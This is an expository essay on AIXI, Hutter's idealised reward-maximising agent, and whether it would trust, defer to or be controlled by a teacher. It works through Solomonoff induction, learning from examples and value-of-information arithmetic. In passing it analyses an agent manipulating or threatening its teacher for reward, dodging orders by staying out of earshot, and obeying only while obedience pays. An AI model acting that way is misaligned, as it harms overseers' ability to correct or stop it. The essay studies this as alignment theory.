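# Would a pure reward maximiser such as AIXI trust and defer to a teacher?

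## What is AIXI, and what is a teacher to it?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power. It starts out knowing almost nothing about its surroundings, learns to predict them, and chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in a 2000 paper and described it in a 2005 book, according to *New intro textbook on AIXI*, a post about a later student textbook by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt. The model combines two older theories. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, covers prediction, and sequential decision theory covers how to choose actions given those predictions. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can finish the calculation, but researchers use it to study what a perfectly capable reward maximiser would do.

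In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) wrote that AIXI would listen to and trust a teacher, and a few lines later listed manipulating or threatening the teacher for more reward. Whether these behaviours are compatible depends on what AIXI computes and what a teacher can be to an agent that computes only that.

In each cycle *k*, AIXI outputs an action, such as a limb movement or a chess move, and its environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. This repeats for *m* cycles, the agent's lifetime. Rewards can be rare. A chess player might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 in every other cycle. "Environment" here means everything that receives the agent's actions and produces its observations and rewards.

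*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and its environment as two programs that exchange symbols on two shared tapes. Each program also has a work tape that the other cannot read, so the agent sees only the environment's outputs and has to guess the program that produces them.

### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff's method of prediction keeps every program that could have produced the data so far and gives the shorter ones more weight. Hutter's lecture slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate this with the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. Most people continue it with 5, but the formula *i*⁴ − 10*i*³ + 35*i*² − 49*i* + 24 also gives 1, 2, 3, 4, followed by 29. Both rules fit the data, but 5 is the better bet because "count upwards" is much shorter to write down than the formula.

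Kolmogorov complexity is an exact measure of how much "writing down" something takes. K(*x*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes some fixed universal computer *U* print *x*. A million ones in a row have low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost always have high complexity, because no program that prints them is much shorter than the list itself.

From this comes Solomonoff's starting distribution, the universal prior, usually written ξ. Feed the universal computer with coin flips instead of a program, and ask how likely it is that the output begins with *x*. Any particular program of *n* bits turns up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so

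$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)} \;\ge\; 2^{-K(x)}$$

where ℓ(*p*) is the length of program *p* and the star stands for any continuation. A single ten-bit program weighs as much as 1,024 programs of twenty bits.

AIXI learns by discarding programs whose output differs from what has actually happened. The remaining programs keep their relative weights. Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, however, that an unlikely observation lowers the weight of a probabilistic environment without eliminating it. One wrong answer from a teacher therefore eliminates the hypothesis "this teacher is always right", but only reduces "this teacher is right nineteen times in twenty" to a twentieth of its former weight.

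People have long disputed how neutral this prior is. The length of a program depends on the choice of *U*. Switching computers changes K by at most a fixed number of bits (the length of an interpreter), but that number can be large. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, contrasts the theory with the standard Bayesian view that no prior is universal, because every prior carries assumptions that suit some circumstances and fail in others. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) defends the theory with a theorem that, from a given informational starting point, a rival predictor can do better only to the extent that it has information about the data built in beforehand. These two positions are closer than they sound, since the starting point is itself an assumption. The number of bits separating an honest teacher from a deceitful one therefore depends partly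 on the choice of computer.

### The formula

To get from prediction to action, Hutter lets each program take the agent's actions as input and print observations and rewards in return. AIXI's action in cycle *k* is then

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

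It reads most easily from the right.

- *q* is a program that plays the part of the environment. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that, given these actions, print exactly these observations and rewards. The string includes the past, so a program that gets any earlier cycle wrong contributes nothing.
- The square bracket holds the reward that the agent would collect from now until the end of its life.
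- Each sum over *o* and *r* averages over what the environment might return, and each "max" picks the best action open to the agent at that point. They alternate because the agent will have seen the response to one action before it has to choose the next. A chess player who works through moves and replies does much the same.
- "arg max" asks for the best action itself, where "max" would give only its value.

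Suppose one cycle remains and only two programs still fit what AIXI has observed. One is 10 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for pressing the left button and 0 for the right. The other is 12 bits long and does the reverse. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the left button has an expected reward of 0.8 and the right button 0.2, and AIXI presses left. With more cycles to go, AIXI would also count the reward it could gain by learning which program is the real one. It has no separate drive to explore, and does so when it estimates that the information will bring in at least as much reward as it gives up to get it.

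*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, states that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments under the universal prior. AIXI is the best possible agent in this average sense, but not in every environment. Hutter gives a small example to show why no agent could be. In one world, the first action decides between reward 1 forever (heaven) and reward 0 forever (hell). A second world is identical except that the two actions are swapped. An agent that does not know which world it is in must still choose, and either action leads to hell in one of them. A warning before the first action would solve the problem for an agent that could understand it, but an AIXI with no experience yet could not.

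### What the learning guarantee covers

Let μ be the true environment, which may involve chance but has to be computable. For a sequence of bits, write μₜ for the true probability that the next bit is 0 given everything so far, and ξₜ for the probability that the universal prior assigns to it. Solomonoff proved that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\big[(\xi_t - \mu_t)^2\big] \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu) + \text{constant}$$

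The left side is the expected squared prediction error, summed over all time. This sum is finite, and apart from the constant, its upper bound is proportional to the complexity of the true environment. If μ takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound is about 347. A forecast that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum, so on average the predictor can be that far off on no more than about 35,000 bits of an endless sequence. This is a remarkably strong result for a theorem that assumes only that the environment is computable. However, it limits the total error without limiting when errors occur. A teacher who has been honest for a million cycles can start lying in the next one, and the resulting prediction error would still count toward the same finite total.

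Hutter extends the result to AIXI by taking the actions as given; in the proof they are "pure spectators". Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) spell out a similar step in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. To an onlooker who watches both agent and environment, the whole interaction is one long sequence, so the theorem about sequences applies to it.

But the bound covers only the consequences of actions the agent took, because a sequence records only what happened. Hutter analyses a case that has the form of a lock with a thousand combinations, only one of which gives a reward. An agent that dials one wrong number after another can predict "this will fail" and be right nearly every time, yet it has received no reward and does not know which number works. Hutter concludes that no useful limit on lost reward follows from K(μ) alone, because in such cases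 the number of wrong actions can grow like 2 to the power of K(μ), while the prediction error grows only like K(μ).

Leike makes the same point about values in *Exploration Potential* (2016). The agent learns to predict the value of the policy it follows, but its model of the environment may still be wrong, and it may be unable to judge policies it has never tried. Those may include the best policy, as well as "do what the teacher says" if the agent has never done it.

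### An agent nobody can run

A machine running the formula would have to determine which of infinitely many programs ever print the right history, and the halting problem rules out a general method for that. Sterkenburg presents a short argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can construct a sequence in which each bit is one the predictor gave a probability of 50 percent or less. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor will never learn it.

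AIXI can still be approximated. One algorithm's output eventually settles on AIXI's action, but Hutter admits that it converges too slowly to be useful and that there is no way to tell when it has settled. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness et al., 2010) treats AIXI as a standard of optimality rather than an algorithm, and describes a working agent built by shrinking the set of hypotheses and sampling possible futures. The agent learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

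AIXI is still worth studying, partly because it marks an upper limit. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which sets bounds on engines but doesn't explain how to build one. Wyeth (2026), in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, remarks on another advantage for safety research: because AIXI pursues only an explicit reward signal, people find it hard to fool themselves that it is friendly. Wyeth now directs AIXI Labs, a London non-profit with Hutter as research director. Its central question, according to its 2026 announcement, is how to teach an agent to act on people's behalf without corrupting the ongoing teaching process.

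A commenter under that announcement objected that AIXI solves the wrong problem. Developers use reward as a signal to bring out behaviour they want, usually over short episodes, and AIXI's mathematics does not represent what the signal was meant to convey. This is a fair objection to careless extrapolation from AIXI to trained systems, but it does not affect conclusions about AIXI itself.

### The teacher as part of the environment

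The formula has symbols for actions, observations, rewards, a universal computer, programs and a lifetime, but none for a person. The teacher is part of the environment program *q*, like everything else outside the agent. Hutter says that humans will eventually be the environment with which the agent communicates, and explains the one-way flow of reward by saying that "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". In the formula, the reward is a number that the agent receives once per cycle.

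AIXI has to infer everything about its teacher, including that it has one. Suppose a voice in the room with the two buttons names one of them in each cycle. In some programs, the named button gives the reward. In others, the left button does, whatever the voice names. In still others, the named button gives the reward until cycle 1,000, and the other button does after that. Fifty cycles in which the voice varies and the named button always gives the reward will eliminate the "always left" programs. They won't eliminate the switching programs, whose output is identical to that of the first group up to cycle 1,000. The switching programs get less weight only because they are longer, by the few bits it takes to write "until 1,000". AIXI's trust in the voice is only the balance of weight among such programs.

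AIXI also has to learn how its rewards are generated, and it may get this wrong. In the discussion under the *AIXI perspective* post, one commenter notes that the mechanism that generates rewards is part of the environment, even though the rewards themselves appear in the agent's input.

AIXI's hypotheses are all computable environments, so it can only consider teachers that are computable. A human teacher fits if physics is computable, but a second AIXI does not, because AIXI itself is not computable. Genewein and colleagues list this as a known shortcoming and point to recent work that extends the theory to such cases.

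The word "teacher" covers at least four jobs, and they reach the agent by different routes.

A teacher can give examples. Hutter has in mind a parent who points and says "this is a tree", and later points at another tree and asks what it is. In chess, the examples are recorded games, presented as pairs of a position and the move played, with no explanation. The agent receives examples as observations, and they contain a pattern. Hutter's case for trust concerns the teacher's role of giving examples, and it rests on how easily an agent can reuse that pattern once it has seen it.

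A teacher can give advice or orders, which AIXI also receives as observations. An example shows the right answer to some other case, while advice names an action for the present one, and an order adds that the teacher wants it done. AIXI has no special input for what the teacher wants. It receives "turn left" and "it is raining" as the same kind of input, and either one matters only as far as it helps AIXI predict rewards.

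A teacher can set the rewards, which are the one input that the formula adds up and maximises. A teacher in this role both informs the agent and rewards it, so the agent's success depends on what the teacher does next. In the robot that Hutter imagines, the reward combines the robot's own condition, such as its battery level, with reward or punishment from the teacher.

A teacher can also override the agent or switch it off, and this is the role that AIXI's formula fits worst. In Hutter's model, the agent's computation sits outside the environment, on a tape that the environment cannot touch, so a teacher in the environment cannot stop it. The teacher can still cut the power to the motors or send them a different command. AIXI treats this as one more possible behaviour of the environment, in which the agent's actions make no difference from some cycle on. Cohen, Catt and Hutter study a redesigned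 agent with a mentor who picks some of the actions in its place, but plain AIXI has no such arrangement.

One person often does several of these jobs at once, as parents do. Much of the confusion about whether AIXI would "trust a teacher" comes from proving something about a teacher who does one job and then imagining a teacher who does another.

### Two entries on one list

Hutter introduces his list of social questions by imagining a humanoid robot, like Honda's ASIMO, with an AIXI brain, released into society. The robot would know practically nothing at first, so without a teacher to guide it, it would run out of battery. Hutter thinks even a crude teacher will do, as long as the rewards tend in the right direction. The list's eleven entries cover matters such as drugs, suicide, replication and how one AIXI would get on with another.

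In the entry on "Schooling", Hutter asks whether a pure reward maximiser will "listen to and trust a teacher" and learn to learn from examples, which is faster than learning from reward alone. He answers "Yes" and cites his 2005 book. This is the only yes on the list without a "likely" in front of it. The entry on "Manipulation" has no verdict or reference and reads, in full: "Manipulate or threaten teacher to give more reward." It could be a question missing its question mark, since most of the list consists of questions, but it reads more naturally as a forecast. Hutter adds that many of these matters are essentially unexplored and that the answers probably depend on the robot's upbringing, so neither entry should be relied on too heavily as a considered prediction.

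Still, trust and threats are an odd combination. A pupil who trusts a teacher normally accepts the teacher's authority too, and one who makes threats has usually stopped listening. Among people, trust tends to come with respect, obedience and some concern for the other person. AIXI's formula contains none of these, so each has to be argued for separately or given up. We therefore need to use three words more narrowly than in ordinary speech.

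An agent trusts a teacher if it assigns a high probability to the claim that what the teacher says or shows correctly indicates which actions will be rewarded. AIXI therefore trusts a teacher if, among the programs that still fit its history, most of the weight is on those in which the teacher's signals match the rewards.

An agent defers when it does what the teacher says, or lets the teacher decide, in a case where it would otherwise have acted differently. An agent that was already going to turn left is not deferring if it turns left when the teacher asks.

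The combination lock shows that trust and deference can occur separately. Suppose that opening the lock earns the agent reward, and a teacher says, "The number is 417, and you must never dial it." The agent is 99 percent sure that the number is right, so it dials 417. It trusts the teacher but doesn't defer, and the better the teacher's record for accuracy, the more readily it disobeys. Now suppose that a stranger with a poor record says, "Try 417." The agent gives this only a 5 percent chance of being right, but each of the other 999 numbers has a chance of less than a tenth of a percent. The agent therefore drops its plan to start from 000 and defers to the stranger by dialling 417, even though it thinks the stranger is almost certainly wrong.

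Controllability means people's lasting ability to direct, correct or stop the agent, even when the agent could prevent it. If an agent is too weak to block its off switch, people are in charge for now, but only because it is weak. Steady obedience doesn't establish controllability either. An AIXI that follows every order because doing so has always brought reward is still maximising reward, and its teacher controls it only while obedience remains the most rewarding option it can find.

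## Why did Hutter conclude that AIXI would learn from a teacher?

Hutter's "Yes" rests on an argument about teachers who give examples. An agent that predicts its observations well has to work out the pattern in the teacher's examples anyway, so it needs only a little reward to learn that the pattern is worth using. The 2012 list cites section 6.5 of the 2005 book for this argument, but *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the 2000 paper that introduced AIXI, already gives it in full, and the 2003 article repeats it almost word for word.

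### Pairs and questions

The teacher works from a relation R, a set of correct pairs (*z*, *v*). In one of Hutter's examples, *z* is one of 18 objects, which come in two sizes, three colours and three shapes, and *v* is a property. A big red square pairs correctly with "big", "red" and "square", so a question can have several right answers.

In each cycle the teacher presents either a complete pair or a question, (*z*, ?). In the next cycle the agent outputs an answer *y* and receives a reward of 1 if (*z*, *y*) is in R, and 0 otherwise. To keep the analysis simple, Hutter has the teacher also grade the output after a complete pair, where the agent can earn the reward by repeating the *y* it has just seen.

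Suppose R is a table that gives each 8-bit input a random 8-bit output. The table has 256 entries of 8 bits each, and because they are random it can't be shortened much, so K(R) is about 2,048 bits. Suppose the teacher has shown 10,000 complete pairs with inputs picked at random. A program that prints this history by listing the pairs needs 16 bits for each, or 160,000 bits. A program that contains the table needs to list only the inputs, at 8 bits each, so its length is about 82,000 bits including the table. The universal prior gives this shorter program about 2 to the power of 78,000 times the weight of the one that lists the pairs.

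Hutter makes the same point with a Huffman code, which gives frequent items short codewords and rare ones long codewords. The shortest code for a long run of examples is built around the distribution they came from, and that distribution contains R. So the programs that dominate AIXI's beliefs also contain R, and rewards play no part in putting it there.

AIXI still has to learn how R relates to reward. Hutter calls the missing piece *q*′, a small extension of the program *q* that takes the *z* out of a question, searches for a matching *y* and outputs it. (In AIXI's formula the programs stand for the environment, so strictly speaking the extension is a rule for the reward, "1 if the answer completes a pair", and the maximisation then picks the answer.) Since *q* already contains R, *q*′ can refer to it without repeating it. The length of *q*′ is therefore O(1), which means it is the same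 whether the table has 256 entries or a million. The rewards have to supply only that many bits.

If the teacher asks questions but never shows a complete pair, AIXI can learn about R only from the rewards. The questions contain no information about R. A program that contained the table would be 2,048 bits longer and no better at printing the questions, so the short programs don't contain it. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, and Hutter concludes that learning R this way takes at least K(R) cycles, and in many cases far more.

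### Counting the trials

A teacher who goes through the table once needs 256 complete pairs, each worth 8 bits. A teacher who picks inputs at random needs more because some inputs repeat. On average, the first 256 random pairs cover only about 162 of the entries, and covering them all takes about 1,570 pairs.

With rewards alone, the agent's first guess at an entry is right once in 256 times. The information in that reward is

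$$\frac{1}{256}\log_2 256 + \frac{255}{256}\log_2\frac{256}{255} \approx 0.037 \text{ bits.}$$

The agent almost always gets a 0, which it could have predicted, so it learns very little from it. It learns more from later guesses, as it rules out wrong answers, and with two candidates left it learns a full bit from a guess. An agent that never repeats a wrong answer is equally likely to find the right one on any of its 256 tries, so it needs 128.5 tries on average. The entries are independent, so finding one doesn't help with the next, and the whole table takes an average of 256 × 128.5 = 32,896 trials. This is about 16 times Hutter's minimum of 2,048, and more than a hundred times the number of pairs, 256.

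The agent that saw the pairs also has to learn *q*′. Suppose *q*′ takes 20 bits, and the alternative hypothesis is that the rewards have nothing to do with the pairs. Under that alternative, an answer from the table would earn a reward once in 256 times, so each rewarded answer to a question gives 8 bits of evidence for *q*′. Three rewarded answers give 24 bits, which puts *q*′ ahead by 4 bits, or 16 to 1.

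This assumes that the agent has found the right rule. There are about a million 20-bit strings, and in a bad case the agent could try a great many wrong rules first, as with the combination lock. Hutter wrote in the introduction to his 2000 paper that AIXI establishes supervised learning "very quickly within O(1) cycles". But O(1) only means that the number of cycles is bounded by a constant, and a million is a constant, so it doesn't show that the learning is quick. Hutter's grading scheme does make the bad case unlikely here. "Repeat the second half" is a very short rule, which AIXI should find early from the complete pairs, and "complete the pair from the table" is a small step away from it.

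### Training sequences

A reward carries a full bit of information only if the agent has an even chance of getting it. Hutter therefore advises teachers to start with simple tasks and to reward roughly the better half of the agent's outputs. For the table, a teacher could first reward any answer whose first binary digit is right, then any answer whose first two are right, and so on. Once the agent understands the grading, it learns one digit per trial.

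| How the agent learns the table | Average information per cycle | Cycles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete pairs, each input once | 8 bits | 256 |
| Complete pairs, inputs at random | 1.3 bits | about 1,570 on average |
| Reward for the better half of answers | 1 bit | 2,048 |
| Reward for the exact answer only | 0.06 bits | 32,896 on average |

Solomonoff had the idea of ordering tasks from simple to complex long before AIXI. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, his 1950s report "An Inductive Inference Machine" stressed training sequences and using earlier solutions to solve harder problems. The bibliography *Ray Solomonoff* lists a 1962 paper called "Training Sequences for Mechanized Induction". This ordering helps for the same reason that *q*′ is short. An agent that has learned to add needs only a few more bits to learn to multiply by repeated addition, while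 an agent that starts with multiplication has to find both at once.

A teacher can also provide a lot of knowledge at once. Hutter notes that if the agent receives a document *z* in the first cycle, K(μ|*z*) replaces K(μ) in the bound on its prediction errors. K(μ|*z*) is the length of the shortest program for the true environment that can use *z*. If the first observation contained the whole table, the 2,048 bits would fall to almost nothing. The format hardly matters, provided that a short program can decode it. By this reasoning, a teacher could give AIXI an encyclopaedia at the start, and Hutter admits that this blurs the line between training an agent and programming it.

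### What Hutter takes for granted

Hutter describes an environment without false examples, but AIXI doesn't know this at the start and has to learn it. Occasional errors do little harm, since the right output will still appear more often than any other when the teacher repeats an entry. A consistent error in one entry does more harm. AIXI gives the answer it was taught, gets no reward, and then has to search the other 255 outputs. This takes about 129 trials in all, for an entry that a true example would have settled at once. An error in every entry can do less harm. If the teacher always shows the right output plus one, *q*′ grows by the few bits it takes to write "subtract one", and the examples are as useful as before. The argument needs a stable and simple link between the examples and the rewarded answers, but the examples don't have to be true.

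Hutter also assumes that the teacher draws each example independently and that every correct pair has some chance of appearing. If the teacher never shows an entry of the random table, AIXI can only guess it. When the relation has structure, AIXI doesn't need to see every pair. If the output is always the input with its digits reversed, AIXI will favour that rule over the alternatives after a few pairs, and can then answer questions about inputs it has never seen.

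The answers in R must also be the ones that earn reward. In Hutter's set-up this is true by definition, because the reward is 1 exactly when the answer completes a pair in R. If a chess teacher showed winning games but rewarded losing, the agent would study the games to learn which moves to avoid.

Hutter's argument assumes that the agent's outputs do not affect which examples come next. He calls this a "plausible assumption", but it fits a recorded course better than a human tutor. Suppose a tutor responds to every wrong answer by showing ten new pairs. An agent that knows the right answer may then do better by giving a wrong one, because it loses one reward but learns ten answers that it would otherwise have to guess. The agent still learns from the teacher, but it also influences which examples the teacher shows.

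Finally, the agent must have no other way to raise the reward. If it has one, such as the threats Hutter himself lists, the most rewarding behaviour may not involve R.

Hutter's remaining assumption is that the examples come from a computable source. Later work has gone a long way towards removing it.

### How much of this is a theorem?

The "Yes" is stronger than the argument behind it, which Hutter does not present as a proof. In the 2003 article, he "expects" near-optimal behaviour if the source of examples also has "some separability property", an extra condition of the kind that would rule out cases like the combination lock. He introduces the reasoning about short programs as "some motivation". In 2012 he writes more firmly that "one can show" that AIXI will "listen" to an informative teacher. But he includes this claim in a list of abilities, and says in the same article that the 2005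 book proves some of them and that most remain to be addressed.

Hutter's argument has two steps, and one has held up better than the other. AIXI first learns to predict the teacher's answers, then uses those predictions to earn reward.

A theorem in Hutter, Quarel and Catt's *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives a limit for the first half when the whole sequence is computable. If a program of *k* bits prints the sequence, the predictor's total error, which is the sum of the probabilities it gave to the wrong bit each time, is at most *k* ln 2 plus a constant. A teacher who repeatedly runs through the random table in order produces such a sequence, with *k* only slightly above 2,048, so the limit is about 1,420. This is roughly what one would expect, since the agent has to guess 2,048 unknown bits at even odds on the first pass, for a total error of about 1,024,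 and has little left to get wrong after that.

Real teachers are less orderly. A parent points at whatever tree is nearby, and a program that predicted the parent's choices would be far longer than one that recognised trees. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) studied the extreme case, in which no computable process generates the questions and only the answers follow a rule. Their simplest example is a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before it and the rest are arbitrary. Solomonoff's original theorem gives no guarantee for such sequences. Hutter had posed the problem in his book, and experts failed to solve it for six years.

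The answer depends on whether the weights for the next bit are rescaled to add up to 1. Solomonoff's raw weights add up to less than 1, because some programs stop printing. Lattimore and colleagues proved that, with rescaling, the predictor becomes certain of the bits determined by any computable rule. Without rescaling, it can fail to become certain even of the repeated bits. AIXI's formula uses the raw weights, so the theorem does not automatically apply to it. But this failure is probably harmless for choosing an answer, because the missing probability belongs to programs that stop, and the right bit still ends up with far more weight than the wrong one.

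This result gave no rate of learning. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, gave one for labelling tasks, such as telling black-and-white films from colour ones. If a program of *k* bits gives the right labels within a fixed time limit, the squared errors on the labels add up to at most about *k*³, apart from a constant and some logarithms, however complicated the films are. For computable patterns in general, their bound grows exponentially with *k*. They also found that the sum of the unsquared errors can grow without bound, though very slowly, even when the right label is always 0. But because the sum of the squares is finite, only finitely many errors can exceed any given size, which is enough for the first half of Hutter's argument. Solomonoff (2008), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, also covers question-and-answer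 learning, in which the learner predicts the second element of a pair from the first, and gives a separate convergence theorem for it.

All of these results concern a predictor that observes but does not act. They don't involve rewards, so they don't show whether AIXI will use what it has learned.

The closest thing to a proof of the second half is in Ortega's *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (2026), but it concerns an agent that imitates instead of maximising reward. Each of this agent's hypotheses is a program that generates both sides of the interaction. The agent weighs the programs by how well they predict the world's responses, without counting its own actions as evidence, and then acts as the surviving programs would. Ortega considers a setting much like Hutter's complete pairs and questions, where the agent is sometimes shown the right continuation and sometimes has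 to supply it. He proves that the agent's total divergence from the right continuation is finite. If there is only one right continuation each time, the expected number of mismatches is also finite. The proof works because this agent copies the pattern by design. AIXI has to learn from its rewards that copying increases reward, and Hutter motivates this step but doesn't prove it.

The step is still plausible, because AIXI has to output something when a question comes, it already has the table, and a short rule connects the table to the reward. AIXI would fail to use the examples only if it had an unlucky prior or some reason never to try the rule.

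### Learning without obedience

Hutter's argument does not depend on the examples coming from a person. If a printer produced the same 256 pairs, AIXI would learn the same table and use it in the same way. The argument supports trust in the narrow sense that AIXI learns that a reliable source is reliable, because the teacher never shows a false pair and rewards exactly the answers in the pairs.

In chess, the teacher's examples and the rewards can favour different moves. In Hutter's set-up, a move earns reward for being in R. In an ordinary game, the reward comes from winning, and the teacher's recorded moves are only a guide to how to win. AIXI would play like the teacher for as long as the teacher's moves were the best it could find. Once it could predict that another move was more likely to win, it would play that one. More example games in the teacher's style would change its choice back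 only if they changed its estimate of each move's chance of winning.

A teacher could try to teach obedience as a relation, by showing AIXI pairs such as ("the teacher says stop", "stop moving") and rewarding the right response. By Hutter's argument, AIXI would learn this quickly and would stop on command in new situations. But it would have learned "stop moving" the same way it learned "tree", as the answer that earns a reward, and would obey only while it expected no other action to earn more.

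## When does following a teacher's advice maximise expected reward?

AIXI follows a piece of advice when, given everything it has observed, no other action has a higher expected total reward. Let *h* be the history before the advice and *t* the action that the teacher has just named. Let V(*a* | *h*, *t*) be the total reward AIXI expects if it takes action *a* now and makes the best choices it can afterwards. AIXI follows the advice if

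$$V(t \mid h, t) > V(a \mid h, t) \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

AIXI uses the teacher's advice only as evidence on which it conditions its predictions. It gives an action no extra value because the teacher recommended it, even when actions tie, and Hutter suggests breaking ties alphabetically. Following the advice counts as deference only if AIXI would have chosen a different action without it.

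### Hearing advice and acting on it

Suppose you can bet a dollar at even odds on a horse that you think has a 40 percent chance of winning. The bet loses 20 cents on average, so you don't bet. Then a tipster offers you a free forecast. You think there is a 40 percent chance that the tipster will forecast a win. You would put the horse's chance at 70 percent after a forecast of a win and at 20 percent after a forecast of a loss. If you bet only after a forecast of a win, you make 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.16, or 16 cents on average. So the forecast is worth 16 cents to you before you hear it, even though you expect the tipster to be wrong about a quarter of the time.

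The horse comes from Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, who use it to explain a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967: free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. For an agent that hears one of several messages *o* and then picks an action *a*, the theorem is

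$$\sum_{o} \max_{a} W(o,a) \;\ge\; \max_{a} \sum_{o} W(o,a)$$

where W(*o*, *a*) is the expected reward of *a* after hearing *o*, multiplied by the probability of hearing *o*. On the left, the agent picks the best action for each message. On the right, it picks one action for all of them. The left side can't be smaller, because "do the same thing whatever I hear" is one of the plans it allows. AIXI's formula already has the left-hand form, since each "max" comes after the sum over what the agent will have observed by then.

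The proof applies only if listening takes no money or time, causes no missed opportunities, and does not affect the events that decide the reward. The agent must also maximise expected value, revise its beliefs by conditioning on what it learns, and learn exactly one of a set of mutually exclusive messages.

Ahmed and Salow challenge the last of these with an unmarked clock. Its hand points to one of 60 positions, and a glance tells you the position only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, you learn "52, 53 or 54". Two of those three are even, so you bet on even and lose. If the hand is at an even position, you bet on odd and also lose. If a ticket costs 60 cents and pays a dollar when the bet wins, you would do better not to look. AIXI doesn't have this problem, because each of its observations is an exact string of symbols. Even when a camera image is blurred, AIXI learns exactly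 which image it received. Their other counterexample involves people whose dislike of risk conflicts with maximising expected value, so it doesn't apply to AIXI, which maximises expected reward by definition. AIXI also conditions on what it learns, apart from the small amount of weight it loses to programs that stop printing.

Good's theorem assumes that the agent gives up no reward to get information and that getting it doesn't change the rewards available, but both assumptions can fail for AIXI. During a lecture that lasts fifty cycles, the agent gives up whatever reward it could have earned in that time. And if a teacher punishes disobedience only when the agent has clearly heard the order, hearing the order changes the rewards, so the theorem no longer applies and AIXI may do better by staying out of earshot.

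The teacher doesn't need to be honest for its advice to be useful, because an agent can correct for advice that is always wrong, just as it can correct for examples that are always off by one. Hutter asked whether AIXI would "listen to and trust" a teacher, and it is easier to show that AIXI would listen than that it would trust.

### Six confirmed tips

Whether AIXI should act on advice depends on how reliable the teacher is and on what else AIXI could do. Suppose that in each cycle one of two boxes contains a reward of 1 and the other is empty. The teacher names a box. AIXI can open that box, open the other one, or leave both closed and take a safe reward of 0.8. In this example, opening the other box never has an expected reward above 0.5. AIXI sees inside both boxes at the end of the cycle, so it learns whether the teacher was right whatever it chose.

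Suppose only two hypotheses matter. One is a "reliable teacher" program with weight 2⁻¹⁰, in which the box the teacher names always has the reward. The other is a "random teacher" program with weight 2⁻⁵, in which the teacher tosses a coin. The odds start at 32 to 1 against reliability. Each confirmed tip doubles the odds in favour, because the reliable teacher was certain to be right and the random one had an even chance. Equivalently, a program that prints a random teacher's tips needs one more bit for each coin toss, which halves its weight.

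If *p* is the probability that the teacher is reliable, the named box has an expected reward of *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5*p*. This is more than 0.8 when *p* is more than 0.6.

| Confirmed tips | Odds (reliable : random) | Probability of reliable | Expected reward from following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 32 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 1 : 8 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1 : 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 : 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
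| 6 | 2 : 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 4 : 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 32 : 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

AIXI takes the safe reward for six cycles and opens the named box in the seventh. At that point it still assigns a probability of one in three to the teacher tossing a coin. A single wrong tip would eliminate the reliable program, and AIXI would return to the safe reward permanently.

The number six depends on both the safe reward and the teacher. If the safe reward were 0.4, AIXI would follow the first tip, even though it considered the teacher almost certainly random. If the safe reward were 0.99, AIXI would follow a tip only if *p* were above 0.98, so it would wait for eleven confirmed tips. To infer an agent's trust from its obedience, we therefore need to know what its alternatives were.

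### Testing the teacher by following

If nobody opens the boxes afterwards, AIXI can check a tip only by following it. Each time it tests a random teacher this way, it gives up 0.3 reward on average, the difference between 0.8 and 0.5. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes this trade-off for learning agents in general, where exploration reduces reward now and may lead into traps, but may increase reward later.

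The best way to test this teacher is to follow every tip until one fails, then take the safe reward from then on. A random teacher fails after two tips on average, so the test costs 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 if the teacher is random. If the teacher is reliable, AIXI gains 0.2 in every remaining cycle. With *m* cycles left and odds of 32 to 1 against reliability, testing pays when

$$0.2\,m > 32 \times 0.6, \quad \text{that is, when } m > 96.$$

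An AIXI with 1,000 cycles to live will therefore follow the first tip, although it gives the teacher only a 3 percent chance of being reliable, while one with 50 cycles to live will never follow a tip. The long-lived agent defers before it trusts the teacher because following the tip helps it find out whether the teacher is reliable.

Over those 1,000 cycles, testing adds about 5.5 to the expected reward of 800 from always playing safe. If somebody else opened the boxes for the agent, as in the first version, the advice would add about 6.0, so having someone else check would raise the agent's expected reward by about 0.5.

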